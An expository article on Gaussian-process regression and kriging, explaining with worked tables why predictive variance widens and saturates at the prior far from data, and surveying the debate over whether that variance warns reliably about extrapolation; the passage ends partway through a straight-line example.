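# Gaussian-process uncertainty far from data and its use as a warning about extrapolation

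## How Gaussian-process regression predicts, near data and far from it

Gaussian-process regression predicts a continuous quantity from a limited number of measurements. Given the gold content of a few boreholes, or the output of a few runs of a slow computer simulation, it returns a prediction for any new location or setting, along with a variance that measures how far off the prediction may be. The variance is small near the measurements and rises further away, where the prediction drifts back towards the value the user assumed at the start. Many users read the rise as a warning that the model is predicting outside the region its data cover. How reliable this warning is depends on where the variance comes from.

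The method developed in mining, where in the early 1950s the South African engineer Danie Krige found ways to estimate ore grades between samples. About a decade later, the French mathematician Georges Matheron formalized them and named the technique kriging. Such estimates are difficult because the samples make up a billionth of a deposit's volume or less, according to *Checks and measures of performance for kriging estimates* by Deutsch, Szymanski and Deutsch. Foresters and meteorologists worked out similar methods in the same years, and the theory for time series goes back to Norbert Wiener and Andrey Kolmogorov in the 1940s. *Regression*, the second chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's standard textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006), describes the later steps. O'Hagan presented the general theory in 1978 and applied it to one-dimensional regression problems. Williams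 and Rasmussen brought it into machine learning in 1996, prompted by a link between Gaussian processes and infinitely large neural networks.

### The prior and its kernel

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions under which the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The process gives a mean for the value at each input and a covariance for each pair of values, which together determine this joint distribution. Adding more inputs doesn't change the joint distribution of the values at the original ones, so a user who wants a prediction at one point can ignore the infinitely many others.

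Two functions define a GP, the prior mean and the kernel. The prior mean m(x) is the prediction at x before any data. Most users set it to zero, often after subtracting the average from their measurements. The kernel k(x, x′) is the assumed covariance between the unknown function's values at x and x′. Its value at a single input, k(x, x), is the prior variance, the model's variance at x before any data.

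The best-known kernel is the squared exponential. With r for the distance between x and x′, it is

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−r² / 2ℓ²)

where s² is the prior variance and ℓ is the length-scale, which sets how far apart two inputs must be before their values are nearly uncorrelated. At a distance of one length-scale the correlation is 0.61, at two it is 0.14 and at three it is 0.01. Functions drawn from this prior have derivatives of every order. The statistician Michael Stein considered that much smoothness unrealistic for many physical processes, as Rasmussen and Williams report, and recommended the Matérn family instead. Two of its members are common in machine learning:

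Matérn 3/2: k(x, x′) = s² (1 + √3 r/ℓ) exp(−√3 r/ℓ)

Matérn 5/2: k(x, x′) = s² (1 + √5 r/ℓ + 5r²/3ℓ²) exp(−√5 r/ℓ)

Functions under the Matérn 3/2 kernel have one derivative, and those under the 5/2 kernel have two. The Matérn kernels also have longer tails than the squared exponential. At a distance of five length-scales, the Matérn 3/2 correlation is about 0.002 and the squared exponential correlation is about 0.000004. Although both are tiny, the difference matters when there are many data points, as a calculation below illustrates.

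Duvenaud writes in *The Kernel Cookbook*, an online guide, that the kernel determines almost everything about how a GP generalizes. He gives this as the reason two leading GP software packages deliberately provide no default kernel.

Measurements rarely equal the function's value exactly, so the usual model is y = f(x) + ε, where ε is independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance σ². The length-scale, the prior variance and the noise variance are called the hyperparameters. Users mostly estimate them from the training data, but this section treats them as known.

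### One observation

Take a single measurement y at an input x₁, and suppose someone wants the function's value at a new input x∗. Before the measurement, y and f(x∗) are jointly Gaussian. The variance of y is s² + σ², the variance of f(x∗) is s², and their covariance is k∗ = k(x₁, x∗). Conditioning on the measured value, a standard operation on Gaussian variables, gives

predictive mean = m + k∗ (y − m) / (s² + σ²)

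predictive variance = s² − k∗² / (s² + σ²)

with m for a constant prior mean. Now put in numbers. Let the prior have mean 0, variance 1 and length-scale 1 with the squared exponential kernel, let the noise variance be 0.01, and let the one observation be y = 2 at x = 0.

| Distance from the observation | Correlation | Predictive mean | Standard deviation | Mean ± 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
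| 0 | 1.00 | 1.98 | 0.10 | 1.78 to 2.18 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.20 | 0.80 | −0.39 to 2.80 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.99 | −1.71 to 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.00 | −1.98 to 2.02 |

At the observation itself, the prediction retains 99 percent of the measured value's departure from the prior mean, losing one percent because of the noise. One length-scale away, it retains 60 percent. By three length-scales the observation has practically no influence, and the prediction and interval revert to the prior, which is what the user would have had without measuring anything. Mining engineers track this reversion in simple kriging, the variant with a known mean, where the weights on the data need not add up to one and the remainder goes to the mean. Deutsch and colleagues describe using that remainder as a diagnostic. If the weight on the mean is large, the estimate draws on too few nearby samples, and the engineer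 can widen the search. In the example, the weight on the mean is 0.01, 0.40, 0.87 and 0.99 at the four distances.

The standard deviation grows eightfold over the first length-scale, but by less than one percent between the second and the third. It is 0.99994 at distance 3 and, to five decimals, 1.00000 at both distance 4 and distance 400. This levelling-off at the prior variance is called saturation. A user who looks only at the interval can distinguish an input at distance 1 from one at distance 3, but not one at distance 4 from one at distance 400.

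None of these standard deviations depends on the measured value. If the observation had been y = 200, which is 200 prior standard deviations from the prior mean and so nearly impossible under the model, the predictions would have been a hundred times larger, but the standard deviations would have been the same.

The length-scale, by contrast, changes the column a great deal. One unit away from the observation, the standard deviation is 0.34 with a length-scale of 3, 0.80 with a length-scale of 1, and 1.00 with a length-scale of 0.3. In *Regression*, Rasmussen and Williams make a fuller comparison, in which the same data produce very different intervals at the same inputs. They draw noisy data from a GP with a length-scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then predict with the wrong length-scale, refitting the other two hyperparameters each time. With a length-scale of 0.3, the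 fitted noise drops to 0.00005, the curve bends sharply to pass through every point, and the error bars widen quickly away from each one. With a length-scale of 3, the noise rises to 0.89, and the model fits most of the real variation as noise.

### Many observations

For n observations the formulas keep their shape, with vectors and matrices in place of single numbers. Let **y** be the column of measurements and **m** the column of prior means at the training inputs. Let K be the n × n matrix of covariances among the training inputs, I the identity matrix, and k∗ the column of covariances between the new input and each training input. Then

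predictive mean = m(x∗) + k∗ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (**y** − **m**)

predictive variance = k(x∗, x∗) − k∗ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k∗

In the formula for the mean, **y** − **m** is the difference between the measurements and what the user expected. The inverse matrix discounts those differences for noise and for overlap, since two measurements side by side provide little more information than one. The vector k∗ then weights the result by the assumed covariances between the new input and the training inputs. Equivalently, each training point contributes a bump, which is a copy of the kernel centred on that point and scaled to fit the data, and the prediction is the prior mean plus the total height of the bumps at x∗. The prediction returns to the prior mean where the bumps have all fallen to zero.

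The variance formula takes the prior variance and subtracts the reduction due to the observations. As in the one-observation case, the formula does not contain the measured values. A user can therefore compute the variance at every input before taking any measurements, which helps in planning where to measure. With the hyperparameters fixed, the variance is also the same whether the model fits its data well or badly.

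The subtracted term is never negative, so the predictive variance cannot exceed the prior variance. Koepernik and Pfaff (2021) prove this in *Consistency of Gaussian Process Regression in Metric Spaces*, and also prove that adding an observation never raises the variance at any input. They show that if the kernel is continuous, the variance shrinks to zero wherever the measurements become dense enough. The user chooses the prior variance beforehand, so no measurement, however surprising, can raise the predictive variance above that limit unless someone changes the hyperparameters.

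### Why the prediction returns to the prior

To prove reversion, we hold the training data fixed and move x∗ away until its covariance with every training input approaches zero. Every entry of k∗ then goes to zero, while (K + σ²I)⁻¹ and **y** − **m** don't change because neither involves x∗. Both terms that contain k∗ therefore go to zero, and so do the differences between the predictive mean and m(x∗) and between the predictive variance and k(x∗, x∗).

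It is also possible to say how fast. A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so every eigenvalue of K + σ²I is at least σ², and every eigenvalue of its inverse is at most 1/σ². It follows that

drop in variance = k∗ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k∗ ≤ |k∗|² / σ²

where |k∗|² is the sum of the squared covariances between the new input and the training inputs. The same reasoning limits the mean, whose distance from m(x∗) is at most |k∗| |**y** − **m**| / σ². If the measurements are free of noise, the smallest eigenvalue of K takes the place of σ², as long as it is not zero.

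The bound is loose. In the one-observation example, it allows the variance to drop by 0.012 at distance 3, about a hundred times the true drop. At distance 1 it allows a drop of 37, which is useless because the prior variance is only 1. The bound is still valuable because it holds for any arrangement of data. If a thousand observations all lie at least four length-scales from the new input, and the prior and noise variances are those of the example, the bound guarantees that the variance with the squared exponential kernel is at least 98 percent of its prior value. The Matérn 3/2 kernel has a longer tail, so the same guarantee requires a distance of about six length-scales.

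For the predictive interval to widen away from the data and then level off, the kernel must meet two conditions. Correlation must decay to zero with distance; otherwise k∗ never vanishes and the data influence predictions everywhere. The prior variance must also be constant, or the predictive variance will return to a level that varies with location. Both conditions hold for a broad class of kernels, which Nickisch and Rasmussen (2008), in *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, describe as a constant variance multiplied by a function of distance over length-scale that decreases to zero. This class includes the squared exponential and Matérn kernels. Ordinary Bayesian linear regression, which is also a GP, meets neither condition, and its variance keeps growing with the size of the input.

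The prior mean can be a fixed trend m(x) supplied by the user, perhaps from a physical theory. The GP then models only the departures from the trend, and far from the data its prediction returns to the trend. The variance formula stays the same, so the width of the interval there doesn't depend on how accurate the trend is.

### Gaps between clusters of data

The argument applies to any new input far from every training point, including one within the range of the data that falls in a large gap.

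This example has ten repeated measurements at one input and ten at another, with each set averaging 2. The prior and noise variance are the same as before. Ten measurements at one input are equivalent to a single measurement of their average with a tenth of the noise variance, so the calculation needs only two observations. Halfway between the two inputs, the model gives the following results.

| Width of the gap | Predictive mean at the midpoint | Standard deviation at the midpoint |
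|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.14 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

When the gap between the clusters is two length-scales wide, both clusters inform the prediction in the middle, and the model interpolates sensibly. When the gap is six length-scales wide, twenty measurements that average 2 on both sides give a prediction of 0.04 in the middle, with an interval about as wide as if there were no data. Under this kernel, a function can easily move well away from 2 and return within six length-scales, so the model does not predict the straight line at 2 that many people would draw across the gap.

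For a cluster with some spread, the measurements also constrain the slope of the function at the cluster's edge, so their influence reaches somewhat further than the table suggests, but the general pattern is the same. In *Gaussian Process Regression*, a chapter of his textbook on computer experiments, Gramacy fits eight evenly spaced points on a sine wave and gets sausage-shaped error bars, narrow at each data point and widest in between. Beyond the last point, they widen until they reach the prior variance, then level off. He concludes that extrapolations far outside the data are not trustworthy, but that they at least behave predictably, which those from polynomial regression often do not.

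Whether a GP is extrapolating therefore depends on how far the input is from the nearest informative measurements, in units of the length-scale. A GP can be extrapolating even at an input between the smallest and largest training inputs, if no informative measurements are close to it.

### Missing data and noise

The variance so far concerns f(x∗), the noise-free value of the function. Someone who wants to know where the next measurement will fall has to add the noise variance:

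variance of a new measurement = predictive variance + σ²

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) uses the customary terms for the two parts, epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process that generates the data, and more data cannot reduce it within the chosen model. For a GP with known hyperparameters, the predictive variance is the epistemic part and σ² is the aleatoric part. Haußmann and colleagues stress that the split depends partly on the model, since a richer model may explain some of what a simpler one treats as noise. The GP fits with the wrong length-scale are an example.

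In the one-observation example, the two parts of the variance are each about 0.01 at x = 0, and a new measurement there has a standard deviation of 0.14. If the user now measures a hundred times at x = 0, the standard deviation of the function value falls from 0.10 to 0.01, while that of a new measurement falls only to 0.10, its lower limit. At distance 3, the standard deviation of the function value does not visibly change from 1.00, and only a measurement closer to that point would reduce it.

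Only the epistemic part can signal extrapolation, because under this noise model σ² is the same at every input. An interval for new measurements includes both parts, so if the noise is large compared with the prior variance, the interval is wide everywhere and barely widens away from the data. For example, with a noise variance of 1 instead of 0.01, the standard deviation of a new measurement rises from 1.22 at the observation to 1.41 far away, which is easy to miss on a plot.

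### Classification

GPs can also predict categories, where reversion takes a different form. With two classes, the GP describes a hidden, or latent, function f(x) that can take any value, and an S-shaped curve turns that value into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability of one class is near 1 when f is large and positive, near 0 when f is large and negative, and one half when f is zero.

Exact calculation is out of reach because class labels are not Gaussian, so practitioners approximate the distribution of f with a Gaussian. Kuss and Rasmussen, in *Assessing Approximations for Gaussian Process Classification*, take the S-shaped curve to be Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The predicted probability at x∗ is then

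Φ( μ∗ / √(1 + σ∗²) )

where μ∗ and σ∗² are the mean and variance of the latent function at x∗. With a zero prior mean, μ∗ is once again k∗ᵀ multiplied by a vector that does not depend on x∗. As k∗ goes to zero, μ∗ goes to zero, and Φ(0) is one half. The logistic curve, the other common choice, leads to the same place: it is symmetric about its midpoint, so averaging it over a Gaussian centred on zero gives one half whatever the variance.

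Farther from the data, the latent mean shrinks and the latent variance grows, and both changes pull the probability towards 0.5. Even with the latent mean fixed at 2, the probability falls from 0.98 when the latent variance is negligible to 0.92 when it is 1 and 0.65 when it is 25.

Near the data, the choice of approximation matters a good deal. For one handwritten digit, Kuss and Rasmussen found a probability of about 18 percent with Laplace's method and below 0.1 percent with expectation propagation, which agreed much better with a slow but accurate sampling method. Far from the data, the two methods agree because the latent mean in both contains the factor k∗, which approaches zero there.

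The probability far from the data is one half because the latent prior mean is zero. With a prior mean of −2 and a prior variance of 1, it would settle at about 8 percent, which a user could easily mistake for a fairly confident prediction.

Even with a zero prior mean, a predicted probability of one half is ambiguous. The classifier gives one half far from any data, but also along the boundary between the two classes, where there may be plenty of data on both sides. The latent variance distinguishes the two cases because it is low at a well-sampled boundary and close to the prior variance far from any data. If software reports only the class probability, users can't tell which case applies.

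## The case for reading the widening interval as a statement of ignorance

To a Bayesian modeller, reverting to the prior is correct. The prior describes what the user believed about the function before measuring anything, and each measurement revises that belief at the inputs it is relevant to. At an input far from every measurement, the user has learned nothing, so the original prediction and width are still right. Cho, Kim and Hazlett (2024), in *Inference at the data's edge*, an introduction to GPs for social scientists, call this width the "full ignorance" value. On this view, a model's output should show clearly when the model has no relevant data. A GP does this without an extra rule, because the formula that narrows the interval near the data leaves it wide everywhere else.

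### Coverage on average

The view has a theorem behind it. The theorem concerns coverage, the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the stated interval. Assume that the true function is a random draw from the prior, with the same mean, kernel and hyperparameters that the model uses, and that the noise is Gaussian with the variance the model uses. The measurements **y** and the value f(x∗) are then jointly Gaussian in reality as well as in the model. Given **y**, the value f(x∗) has a Gaussian distribution, and its mean μ∗ and standard deviation σ∗ are the ones the GP returns. It follows that

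z = (f(x∗) − μ∗) / σ∗

is a standard normal variable, which lies between −1.96 and 1.96 with probability 0.95. Hence

P( |f(x∗) − μ∗| ≤ 1.96 σ∗ given **y** ) = 0.95 for every **y**

and because the probability is the same for every set of measurements, it is also 0.95 on average over them. The distance from x∗ to the data appears nowhere in the argument. Errors are larger far from the data, but σ∗ is larger in proportion, so the 95 percent interval has 95 percent coverage at a tenth of a length-scale and at a hundred.

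The 95 percent coverage is an average over functions as well as over noise. The earlier example had one observation at x = 0, a prior variance and length-scale of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01. If the true function has f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 2, the interval at x = 1 contains the true value in 99.7 percent of repetitions of the measurement, but if f(0) is 0 instead, it practically never does. At ten length-scales the interval is −1.96 to 1.96 whatever the measurement, so coverage is 100 percent for the 95 percent of functions whose value there lies in that range and zero for the others. A user has only one function and cannot tell which group it belongs to by repeating the measurement at x = 0.

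Misses also cluster by location. If a function lies outside the interval at one distant input, it probably lies outside at inputs a small fraction of a length-scale away. The intervals miss at about 5 percent of inputs over a stretch of many length-scales, but they may miss at every input in a short stretch.

The result holds for Bayesian intervals in general. In *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach*, the particle physicists Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues (2004) prove that coverage averaged over the prior equals the stated level. They consider this "of academic rather than practical interest", especially with a flat prior, where very large parameter values dominate the average. A GP prior avoids that problem because it concentrates around its mean. They also warn that a 95 percent Bayesian interval can have zero coverage for some values of the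 parameter, and the example shows that this warning applies to GPs.

Average coverage alone is a weak reason to prefer the GP's interval. An interval of −1.96 to 1.96 at every input also has 95 percent coverage over draws from this prior, even though it doesn't depend on the data. The GP's interval is better because it is the shortest one with 95 percent probability given the measurements, so it is wide only where the measurements are uninformative.

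This reading depends on the prior mean and the kernel being right. *Conformal Approach To Gaussian Process Surrogate Evaluation With Coverage Guarantees* (2024) cautions that GP intervals can become much less reliable in practice when either is wrong.

### Three models beyond the edge of the data

Much of the appeal of GPs comes from how other methods behave when they extrapolate. Cho and colleagues drew a smooth function at random, generated data for inputs between −3 and 1, and fitted three models: a quadratic by ordinary least squares, kernel regularized least squares (KRLS), and a GP with the same kernel as KRLS. Hainmueller and Hazlett introduced KRLS in 2014; it minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on complicated curves. Cho and colleagues then extended all three models to x = 3.

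Within the training range, KRLS and the GP produced nearly the same curve and similar 95 percent bands, and both bands contained the true function. Beyond x = 1, the KRLS band collapsed. The quadratic's band widened but missed the true function, and only the GP's band contained it out to x = 3. The comparison used a single function, so it illustrates the mechanism but provides little evidence of how often each method succeeds.

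KRLS and the GP agree on the curve because both add up the same kernel-shaped bumps, one for each training point. They differ in where the variance comes from:

KRLS variance = k∗ᵀ V k∗

GP variance = k(x∗, x∗) − k∗ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k∗

V is the estimated covariance matrix of the bumps' heights. In both formulas, the term containing k∗ vanishes far from the data. For KRLS that term is the entire variance, while for the GP it is how much the data reduce the prior variance. In the one-observation example, with the noise variance known, the two standard deviations are as follows.

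| Distance from the observation | KRLS | GP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 1.00 |

The KRLS column is correct, but it measures only how much the fitted curve would move if the noise in the data had been different. Three length-scales from the data, the curve is at the mean whatever the observed values, so it would hardly move, even if the true function is far from the mean.

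The quadratic's band widens because its variance grows as the input moves away from the average training input, which has little to do with missing data. Cho and colleagues note that once the mean and covariance of the training inputs are fixed, the variance at a given point is the same whether the point is among the data or in a gap.

### Comparing groups that barely overlap

The difference matters in studies that compare treated and untreated people. If the groups differ in age, for example, an analyst can fit a separate model of the outcome to each group and subtract one prediction from the other at each age. At ages where one group has no members, that group's model is extrapolating.

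Cho and colleagues simulated treated people at inputs between −3 and 1 and untreated people between −2 and 3, with a true effect of 3 everywhere. Over 1,000 random functions, with 500 observations each, the GP's intervals covered the true effect close to 95 percent of the time where the groups overlapped and more often where they didn't. A linear model's intervals covered it too rarely throughout. BART, a Bayesian method that adds up many small decision trees, covered it too often inside the overlap and too rarely outside, and its intervals had almost constant width.

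Those random functions were sums of ten Gaussian bumps, which is close to what the GP's prior produces. For the journal version, published in 2026, the three authors switched to random quadratics to favour the GP's rivals. The GP's coverage was still about right where the groups overlapped, but outside the overlap it fell as low as 75 percent. BART's coverage fell below 50 percent on one side and below 25 percent on the other. So even with an unsuitable prior, the widening band did much better than the band of constant width, although it fell short of its intended 95 percent coverage outside the overlap.

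The shortfall arises partly because the band stops widening far from the data. Cho and colleagues rescale the outcomes to a variance of 1 and give the prior the same variance, so once the prediction has returned to the sample mean, the band for the function extends 1.96 sample standard deviations on either side of that mean. Suppose the true function is x + x², the training inputs are spread evenly from −3 to 1, and noise accounts for half the variance of the outcomes. The outcomes then have a mean of 1.3 and a standard deviation of 2.3, and the upper edge of the band levels off at 5.9. The true function has already reached 12 at x = 3 and keeps rising, so it must eventually leave the band. The 2024 version already concedes that the outcome's variance may differ where the user wants predictions. The 2026 version recommends a kernel that lets functions keep growing for extrapolation this far.

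### Choosing where to measure next

Reading the variance as missing information works best for planning measurements. When the hyperparameters are fixed, the variance does not depend on the measured values, so a user can work out beforehand how much a measurement would reduce it. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (Brochu, Cora and de Freitas, 2010) points out that a user who always measures next where the variance is highest can schedule the entire series before seeing any results.

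A better rule is to measure at the location that would leave the smallest total variance over the whole region of interest. *Conditional Karhunen-Loève expansion for uncertainty quantification and active learning* (2019) gives the standard form of this rule. In practice, users often approximate it by measuring where the current variance is highest.

Measuring where the variance is highest can lower the average variance less than measuring elsewhere. Suppose the region runs from 0 to 4 in the one-observation example, where the average variance is 0.78. The variance is highest at x = 4, and a measurement there would lower the average to 0.56. A measurement at about x = 2.5 would lower it to 0.36, because it reduces uncertainty on both sides, whereas half the influence of a measurement at the edge falls outside the region.

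Brochu and colleagues may have encountered the same problem in a small user study. Five people searched for a target among images of 38 materials by repeatedly picking the closer of two images, with 50 trials per method. When the software chose the new image by highest variance, the search took 17.9 clicks on average, hardly better than the 18.4 for random choice. It took 8.6 with a rule that also considered how promising each image looked. They suspect that the highest-variance rule kept choosing images from the corners of the parameter space, which add little information about the others. However, the task was to find one image, which puts a rule that only explores at a disadvantage.

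In *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes*, Krause, Singh and Guestrin (2008) place sensors where they would reveal the most about the locations left without one. They prove that finding the best set of locations is NP-complete, which in practice rules out an exact solution for large networks, so users add sensors one at a time.

For all these purposes, the variance only has to rank locations correctly. If the true prior and noise variances are four times what the user assumed, every predictive variance is a quarter of what it should be, but the rules still select the same locations. A wrong length-scale does change the selection.

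### Gaussian processes in the leaves of a tree

Some researchers value this behaviour enough to build it into models that lack it. A regression tree sorts inputs into groups, called leaves, and predicts the average training outcome in each leaf. Its predictions therefore never fall outside the range of the training outcomes, and they stay constant however far the input moves beyond the data.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees*, Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski (2026) fit a GP in every leaf of a tree. The tree is oblique because each split uses a weighted sum of the inputs, and Bayesian because the weights are uncertain. To make a prediction, they sample the weights many times, send the input down the tree each time and combine the results. The total variance is the average variance within the leaves plus the variance between predictions from different samples.

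Within a leaf, the GP takes over gradually. Let d be the distance of the input from the centre of the leaf's training inputs, measured relative to their spread in each direction. With a threshold τ and a constant T that sets how abrupt the change is,

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − τ)/T))

prediction = (1 − w) × leaf average + w × GP mean

variance = (1 − w) × small constant + w × GP variance

The leaf behaves like one in an ordinary tree when an input is well inside the threshold, where w is close to 0, but the GP determines both the prediction and the variance when the input is well outside it, where w is close to 1. The warning therefore depends on both the GP and a separate distance test. Because the test measures distance from the leaf's centre, an input in a gap between two clusters can fall within the threshold and receive the small constant variance, even though a GP alone would give a wide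 interval.

On 20 standard data sets, the version with GPs had lower error than the original tree on 14, the same on one and higher on five. The comparison is somewhat biased in its favor, because Andonovikj and colleagues tried two kernels on each portion of test data and kept whichever had the lower error on that portion. They also tested extrapolation directly by training on a linear function of three inputs between 0 and 1 and testing on inputs between 1.3 and 2. There the GP version had much lower error than the original tree, and its average uncertainty was higher than in a milder test between 0.8 and 1.5. They report that the uncertainty rises with distance, which is evidence that it can be used to flag extrapolation. They don't report how often the intervals contained the true values, so it is unclear whether the intervals were wide enough.

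### An assumption in writing

The width of a GP's interval far from the data depends on the user's choice of kernel and prior variance, so critics can object that it is arbitrary. Defenders of the Bayesian view can accept this and reply that every extrapolation rests on an assumption. Extending a quadratic assumes that the function remains a parabola, and using an ordinary tree assumes that the outcome stays at the leaf's average. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2026) describes extrapolation as straightforward in parametric models, where the formula fixes the function's shape everywhere in advance. A GP's assumption is written down as a mean and a kernel, so a critic can replace either and see what changes. For many kernels, the band also measures the worst-case disagreement between functions that fit the same data, as *Let Time Tell* (Cho,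 2026) derives.

In a study of handgun sales, Cho and colleagues show why this openness is useful. They fitted GPs to seven years of monthly background checks, a stand-in for sales, and projected them forward as if the US Supreme Court had not struck down Washington, D.C.'s handgun ban in June 2008. In Vermont, with a kernel that allowed for smooth variation, yearly cycles and linear growth, many of the observations over the four years after the ruling fell outside the band. Replacing linear growth with quadratic growth widened the band enough to include almost all of them. To claim that the ruling raised sales in Vermont, an analyst therefore has to argue, on grounds from outside the data, that growth would otherwise have been linear.

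## The case that the interval reports assumptions rather than error

Critics of the Bayesian reading agree that the interval far from the data reproduces the user's assumptions, but they object that someone about to act on a prediction wants to know how wrong it may be. The variance depends on the hyperparameters and on where the user measured, but not on the measured values. Far from the data, it no longer depends on the measurement locations either, and reflects only the user's initial guess about the function's range.

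### Two functions with the same variance

The variance formula contains only assumed covariances and the noise variance, so if the hyperparameters are fixed, any two functions measured at the same inputs get the same variance everywhere.

Suppose a user measures two functions at x = 0 and x = 2, with the same prior as before (mean 0, variance 1, length-scale 1, noise variance 0.01). The first function is nearly flat and gives 0.1 and −0.1. The second varies widely and gives 50 and −50. At x = 1 the two measurements of each function have equal weights and cancel, so both functions have a predictive mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.60. The model therefore gives the same interval, −1.2 to 1.2, for both, although the first changed by 0.2 between the measurements and the second by 100.

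Goovaerts (2019), in *Kriging Interpolation*, calls this a limitation. He writes that a prediction from five observations should intuitively be much less reliable if they range from 1 to 1,000 than if they range from 1 to 10.

A Bayesian can reply that the formula is right to leave the measurements out if the model is correct. Let e be the error, f(x∗) minus the predictive mean. Its covariance with the measurements is

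k∗ᵀ − k∗ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (K + σ²I) = 0

The error and the measurements are jointly Gaussian, so zero covariance makes them independent. The measured values therefore give no information about the size of the error.

This reply depends on the model being right. Measurements of 50 and −50 lie fifty prior standard deviations from the prior mean, so anyone who sees them should conclude that the prior variance is wrong. If the user re-estimates it by maximum likelihood, keeping the length-scale and the ratio of noise to prior variance fixed, the standard deviation at x = 1 becomes 32 for the wild function and 0.06 for the flat one. The outputs now affect the predictive variance, but only by multiplying it by the same factor across the whole input space.

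### The dispute over the kriging variance

Geostatisticians call the same quantity the kriging variance and have argued about it since at least the 1980s. Most use ordinary kriging, which, unlike the simple kriging described earlier, estimates the mean from the data. Its variance formula also doesn't include the measured values.

André Journel of Stanford University, an early critic, argues in *Fundamentals of Geostatistics in Five Lessons* (1989) that an error variance alone does not give a confidence interval. The user must also assume a shape for the distribution of errors, usually Gaussian. Journel considers the Gaussian assumption reasonable for measurement errors in a well-controlled laboratory but questionable for spatial interpolation errors.

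Journel's alternative, indicator kriging, uses the measured values directly. The user picks a threshold, marks each measurement 1 if it is at or below the threshold and 0 if it is above, and takes a kriging-weighted average of the marks. This average estimates the probability that the unknown value is at or below the threshold. Repeating the procedure for several thresholds gives a distribution, once the user has corrected any case where a higher threshold got a lower probability. The distribution is wide where nearby measurements disagree widely. Journel doesn't present it as objective, and writes that an interval taken from it is only as reliable as the model behind it.

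The warnings continued through the 1990s. In *Pierre Goovaerts on Kriging Variance, Stationarity, and Cross-Validation*, a message to a geostatistics mailing list, Goovaerts (1998) wrote that people often misuse the kriging variance as a measure of reliability. He cited Journel, Margaret Armstrong and his own textbook as having said so before. This use assumes that the error variance doesn't depend on the data values, which is rarely true because local variability usually changes across a study area. He also saw little use for the kriging variance in planning, because he thought it only showed where samples were few: "You don't need geostat for that!" That goes too far, because in the earlier planning example the variance formula favoured a location well inside the region, whereas a map of sampling density would have pointed to the far edge.

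Goovaerts suggested several repairs. One is to rescale the variance in each neighbourhood to match the spread of the measurements there, which leaves the predictions unchanged. Rescaling can't help with extrapolation, because a neighbourhood without measurements has no spread to match. Another is to work with logarithms when errors grow with the values, although converting back makes the results very sensitive to the fitted covariances.

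Jorge Yamamoto proposed a different replacement in 2000. His interpolation variance is

S² = Σ λᵢ (yᵢ − prediction)²

where the λᵢ are the ordinary kriging weights. It measures how much the nearby observations disagree with the prediction made from them. In the example with two measurements, S is 0.1 for the flat function and 50 for the wild one.

In *Comparison Between Kriging Variance and Interpolation Variance as Uncertainty Measurements*, da Rocha and Yamamoto (2000) tested the two measures on data from the Capanema iron mine in Brazil. They left out each of nearly 7,000 drillholes in turn and predicted its iron and silica content from its neighbours. The interpolation standard deviation was moderately correlated with the actual errors, while the kriging standard deviation was not correlated with them. The difference has a physical cause, which is that pure hematite is 69.9 percent iron,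 so ore near that limit has little room to vary, and errors are larger in poorer ore.

Kriging's 95 percent intervals contained the true value in 82 percent of cases for both iron and silica, compared with 61 percent for iron and 65 percent for silica using Yamamoto's measure. However, da Rocha and Yamamoto divided both standard deviations by the square root of the number of samples, as one would for the mean of a sample. The kriging standard deviation already describes the error at a single point, so dividing it makes the interval too narrow.

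The drillholes were also on a regular grid, 28.8 metres apart. Nearly every point had the same arrangement of neighbours, so the kriging standard deviation took only a few distinct values and could hardly correlate with anything. The test shows that the kriging variance misses differences in local variability when the data are evenly spaced, but not whether it is a useful warning far from the data.

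Gerard Heuvelink and Edzer Pebesma defended the kriging variance in a 2002 conference paper, *Is the ordinary kriging variance a proper measure of interpolation error?* Pebesma holds that the variance measures uncertainty perfectly well as long as a stationary model, one with the same mean and covariance structure everywhere, represents the data well. If variability changes across the area and there are enough data to describe the change, the user should include it in the model or transform the data. He also objected to simulation, which critics recommended as a replacement. If a user generates many random surfaces from the same Gaussian model, all consistent with the measurements, their average and variance only approximate the kriging prediction and kriging variance, which kriging computes directly with much less computation.

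The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about how seriously to take the model. Journel (1993), in *Geostatistics*, regards random function models as tools for data analysis with no significance of their own, which users may adjust or discard. On that view, a variance that is correct only if the model is correct gives little reassurance. Pebesma replies that a stationary model is often suitable, and sometimes the only one available.

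A soil survey in China supports both of them. Li, Milne and Webster (2015), in *Distribution of kriging errors, the implications and how to communicate them*, measured the electrical conductivity of topsoil, an indicator of salt, at 525 points in one field. They divided each squared prediction error by its kriging variance. The ratio averaged 0.993, close to the ideal value of 1, but its median was 0.324, below the 0.455 expected for Gaussian errors. So the variances were right on average, but too large for most sites and too small for the extreme ones. Li, Milne and Webster suspect that a few points differed sharply from their closest neighbours.

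Pebesma's condition is hard to check for extrapolation because it requires the function to vary in the same way outside the region with data as inside it, and measurements from inside cannot show whether it does.

### A straight line beyond the data

Suppose the true function is f(x) = x, and the user measures it at 0, 0.5 and 1, getting exactly 0, 0.5 and 1. The prior and noise variance are the same as before.

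| x | True value | Predictive mean | Standard deviation | Mean ± 2 standard deviations | Error in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.79 to 1.17 | 0.2 |
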